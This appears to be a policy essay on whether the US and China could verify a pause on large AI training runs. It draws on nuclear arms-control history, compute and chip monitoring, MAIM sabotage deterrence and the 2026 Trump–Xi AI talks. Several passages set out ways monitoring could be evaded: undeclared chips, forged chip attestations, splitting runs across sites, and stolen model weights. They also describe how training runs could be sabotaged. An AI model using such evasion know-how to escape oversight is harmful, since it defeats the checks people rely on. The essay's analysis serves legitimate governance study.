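The closest precedent for a conditional pause is the nuclear testing moratorium that began in late 1958 and lasted almost three years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban in Geneva, without a treaty or inspectors. On August 30, 1961, Moscow announced that it would resume, and two days later it began a series of dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. Western instruments detected the tests at once, but the Soviets had prepared for them in secret. An AI company could likewise use a pause to prepare its next training run.

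The Geneva talks had stalled over underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans lowered their demand to seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies and offered two or three. In July 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished it in less than two weeks. Explosions in the air, in space or under water could be detected from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The two countries signed it with Britain that August, almost five years after the talks had begun. Both superpowers then carried out more tests underground than they had conducted before the ban.

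The United States and the Soviet Union held the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) from November 1969 to May 1972 and reached two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each country verified compliance with its own satellites and other "national technical means," and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide launchers from it. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. Satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile, so the agreement left those unlimited, and both countries went on to put more warheads on each missile.

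In 1983 American satellites detected a serious violation of the ABM Treaty: a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989. The Soviet biological weapons program, which satellites could not recognize, stayed hidden much longer. Soviet leaders did not accept regular inspections of their missile bases until they signed a treaty in December 1987.

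These agreements worked best when they limited things that were large, few and visible. They also took years, while Amodei fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months. The rapid finish in 1963 suggests that a narrow agreement could come much sooner than a comprehensive one, but it would leave dangerous work outside it.

### What an inspector could see

Very large AI training runs need buildings and power lines that satellites can photograph. Smaller runs do not, so they are harder to detect, just as underground nuclear tests were harder to detect than tests in the air. The table shows what a 100-day run would need with Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, if the chips did useful work at 40 percent of their top speed and each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

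| Operations in the run | Chips | Power | American homes using as much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 3,400 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 34,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | 340,000 |

A site that draws 400 megawatts is very hard to hide because it needs its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, but a four-megawatt site would fit in an ordinary industrial building. A training run at the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could be done at the smaller site, so a treaty that applied that threshold to China could not rely on satellites alone. Newer chips need even less power for the same run.

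Inspectors could also count chips, starting at the few factories that make advanced ones. Chips already in China, including smuggled ones and Huawei's, would be harder to count. Small errors would matter, because if a country had a million H100s and inspectors could count them only to within 5 percent, it could hide 50,000, enough for a training run of about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

Once inspectors have located the chips, they still need to check what the chips are doing. One way is to have the operator keep records of the work and let inspectors rerun a random sample on hardware they trust. If 1 percent of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) tested a method of this kind that compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy. A few hundred tokens were enough to tell whether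 a provider had secretly substituted a compressed version. This works for models that answer customers, but training runs are harder to check, and rerunning recorded work can't reveal work on chips that the operator never declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, gives the most detailed plan for combining such methods. It describes six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three that depend on people, such as programs for whistleblowers. A country trying to cheat would have to get past all six. The researchers conclude that countries could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. The next table shows where the main methods stood at the end of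 2025.

| Method | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, power data, customs records | In use for other purposes |
| Visits and interviews with staff | Routine in nuclear arms control, untried between rival states in AI |
| Software that estimates a chip's location | Built by Nvidia, optional for customers |
| Signed reports from a chip on the software it is running | On sale, but vulnerable to people with physical access |
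| Rerunning samples of declared work | Demonstrated in research |
| Tamper-proof monitors on chips or their network cables | Mostly proposals |
| Chips that block forbidden training runs | Proposal |

Signed reports can be forged in practice. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which did this by extracting secret keys from processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government that owns the data center could do the same with no time pressure, so inspectors would also need seals, cameras or surprise visits.

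Neither country is likely to trust the other's chips to do the monitoring. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips. Washington would be just as suspicious of a Huawei chip with built-in monitoring. Monitoring devices that engineers from both countries could take apart would avoid this problem, but they still have to be built. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could be a useful trial of monitoring by human inspectors, although letting in Chinese evaluators would be a much bigger step for Anthropic than letting in American ones.

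### What could stay hidden

Better training methods are the largest gap in a limit on training compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at a fixed limit would achieve as much in two years as one eight times as large does today. The limit would therefore have to fall every year to stay equally strict, and both governments would have to agree on each reduction.

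A country could also divide a training run among several sites. Splitting a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten buildings would leave each with about 290 chips and the power demand of a few hundred homes. Training over ordinary internet connections is slower and has mostly produced small models. INTELLECT-1, which volunteers and companies trained across three continents in 2024, took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ limit. A government with private fiber-optic cables could train much larger models.

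Stolen models are even harder to find. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a single portable drive, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Limits on training would not stop anyone from storing or running a stolen copy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, proposed closing most of these gaps in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, restrict research on better methods, and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the draft can exempt smaller groups. But 16 H100s use no more power than about 20 homes, and enforcing the rule would mean searching for equipment that fits in a closet.

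An agreement limited to the largest AI training runs would need much less intrusion than a broader one, and most of the tools for it already exist. It would slow the companies that can afford such runs without stopping research on methods or smaller models. This is a reasonable way to gain a year or two if secret work can't catch up in that time, though it is a poor way to prevent superintelligence permanently. If automated research can make great advances with small runs, the agreement would soon stop being safe.

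### Deterrence by sabotage

A threat could restrain a rival without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and his coauthors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed such a threat, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country would sabotage a rival that was getting close to superintelligence. It would fear domination if the rival could control the system, and disaster for everyone if the rival couldn't. The paper also argues that AI projects are easy to sabotage. The threatened country could begin by spying, then covertly corrupt a training run, then attack the data center's power supply with malware, and as a last resort bomb the site. The paper concludes that no country should rush to build superintelligence,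 because every major power could sabotage the attempt and so none could expect to succeed.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the situation between the great powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke sabotage, put data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is trying to rush ahead. Katzke and Futerman use the threat of sabotage as an argument against racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include "carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the alternatives to a race, but they also list preventive war as a catastrophic risk, which they think is most plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

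The threat of sabotage works only if each country can tell when its rival is making a dash for dominance. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that spies who concentrate on chips and data centers could miss a breakthrough in methods and could also raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the United States makes a dash in a given year, and that Chinese intelligence would detect 80 percent of dashes but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. An alarm would then be right only about 30 percent of the time. If China responded to every alarm with sabotage, it would usually hit a project that was not a bid for dominance.

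Nuclear deterrence avoids most of this trouble because states threaten to retaliate for an attack that nobody could mistake. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike first, on ambiguous evidence, at something built in a rival's own territory. Interfering with a training run might pass as an ordinary cyberattack, but bombing a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and a government might reasonably doubt that its rival would dare. If only quiet sabotage is believable, the threat is weaker than the comparison with nuclear weapons implies. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and the program recovered. An AI company could similarly restore a damaged model from a backup.

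It is also unclear which act should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about AI that improves itself without human researchers, but companies are approaching that point gradually. AI was already speeding up its own development by September 2026, and China responded publicly with complaints and diplomacy. A red line at full automation might come too late for sabotage to help, while one at partial automation would already have made the leading American companies targets.

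Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A company planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on a data center might reconsider if there were even a modest chance of losing it. The threat restrains the leader most, because the leader is the one likely to be within reach of superintelligence. Americans who are attracted to MAIM as a way to stop China should therefore expect China to use it first. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. A government that agreed with him would have reason to stop its own project as well as its rivals'.

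Sabotage seems most useful as a penalty for breaking an agreement. The agreement would define the forbidden act, and inspections would reduce false alarms. If sabotage replaced an agreement, two nuclear powers would have to guess what was happening in each other's data centers.

### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials have so far negotiated over warnings and principles, but not limits on AI development. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Former American arms-control officials discuss that understanding in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which treats it as only a starting point.

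Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments then agreed to an official dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Bessent's plan to "set up a protocol" for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. Bessent did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He therefore saw the US lead as the reason China would talk, whereas the usual claim is that talks would put that lead at risk. He expected to base the rules on American practices and values.

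Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session of the AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations. At the Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi made the dialogue formal and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments used different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue." More importantly, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for a warning or what the warning would contain.

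Trump ruled out a slowdown as the summit ended. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up." Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported Chinese concern that pacing could be used to hamper China's AI.

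### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Before the leaders met again, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's public summary did not mention such an exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that the governments had not announced who would staff the incident channel, what either side should do after a warning, or a separate date for the dialogue session due that month.

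Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, a day after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to chips. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

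The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement goes further than the 2024 principle, which covered only nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA. The two governments have yet to define a major operation or explain how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would also be nearly impossible to verify, because an outside observer can't tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

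Trump made a broader announcement on November 20, saying that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails," as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. He gave no details or timetable and did not commit the United States to slowing down. At the Shenzhen summit he had also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he wants a deal between the two powers that gives no one else a role.

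### Skeptics and optimists

Skeptics can point out that the governments have put little in writing. Zhu Feng, who heads the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg that the summit would not change America's choice to compete and warned against "excessive illusions." China's record with crisis channels is also discouraging. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, when the two rivals might have needed it most. The countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Semafor reported in May that some critics think the AI talks could backfire.

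Optimists think institutions are forming between the two countries. On November 2 and 3, Chinese and American defense officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make stability last beyond the two leaders' friendship. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for AI cooperation "promising." A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considers such institution-building one of the May summit's more profound achievements.

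Cold War history partly supports the optimists. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban, although the Cuban missile crisis was a cause of both. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, looks to a later model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two countries agreed to create in 1987 and that still operate around the clock. Staff at those centers know what to send and when because arms-control treaties specify the notifications, whereas the AI channel has no list of required notifications.

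The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published before the September summit. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two governments can't use the same words for different levels of automation. He also proposes a military hotline for incidents in which an AI system acts on its own.

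The talks are therefore weak evidence for or against the premise that no agreement can be trusted. Beijing has shown that it will discuss the loss of human control, but nobody has publicly asked it to declare its chips or admit inspectors, and Washington has not offered to do either. Existing tools could verify a limit on the largest training runs fairly well, but a ban on superintelligence would need tools and a degree of access that neither country has accepted. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they could agree on which incidents require a warning without either country slowing down or admitting inspectors.
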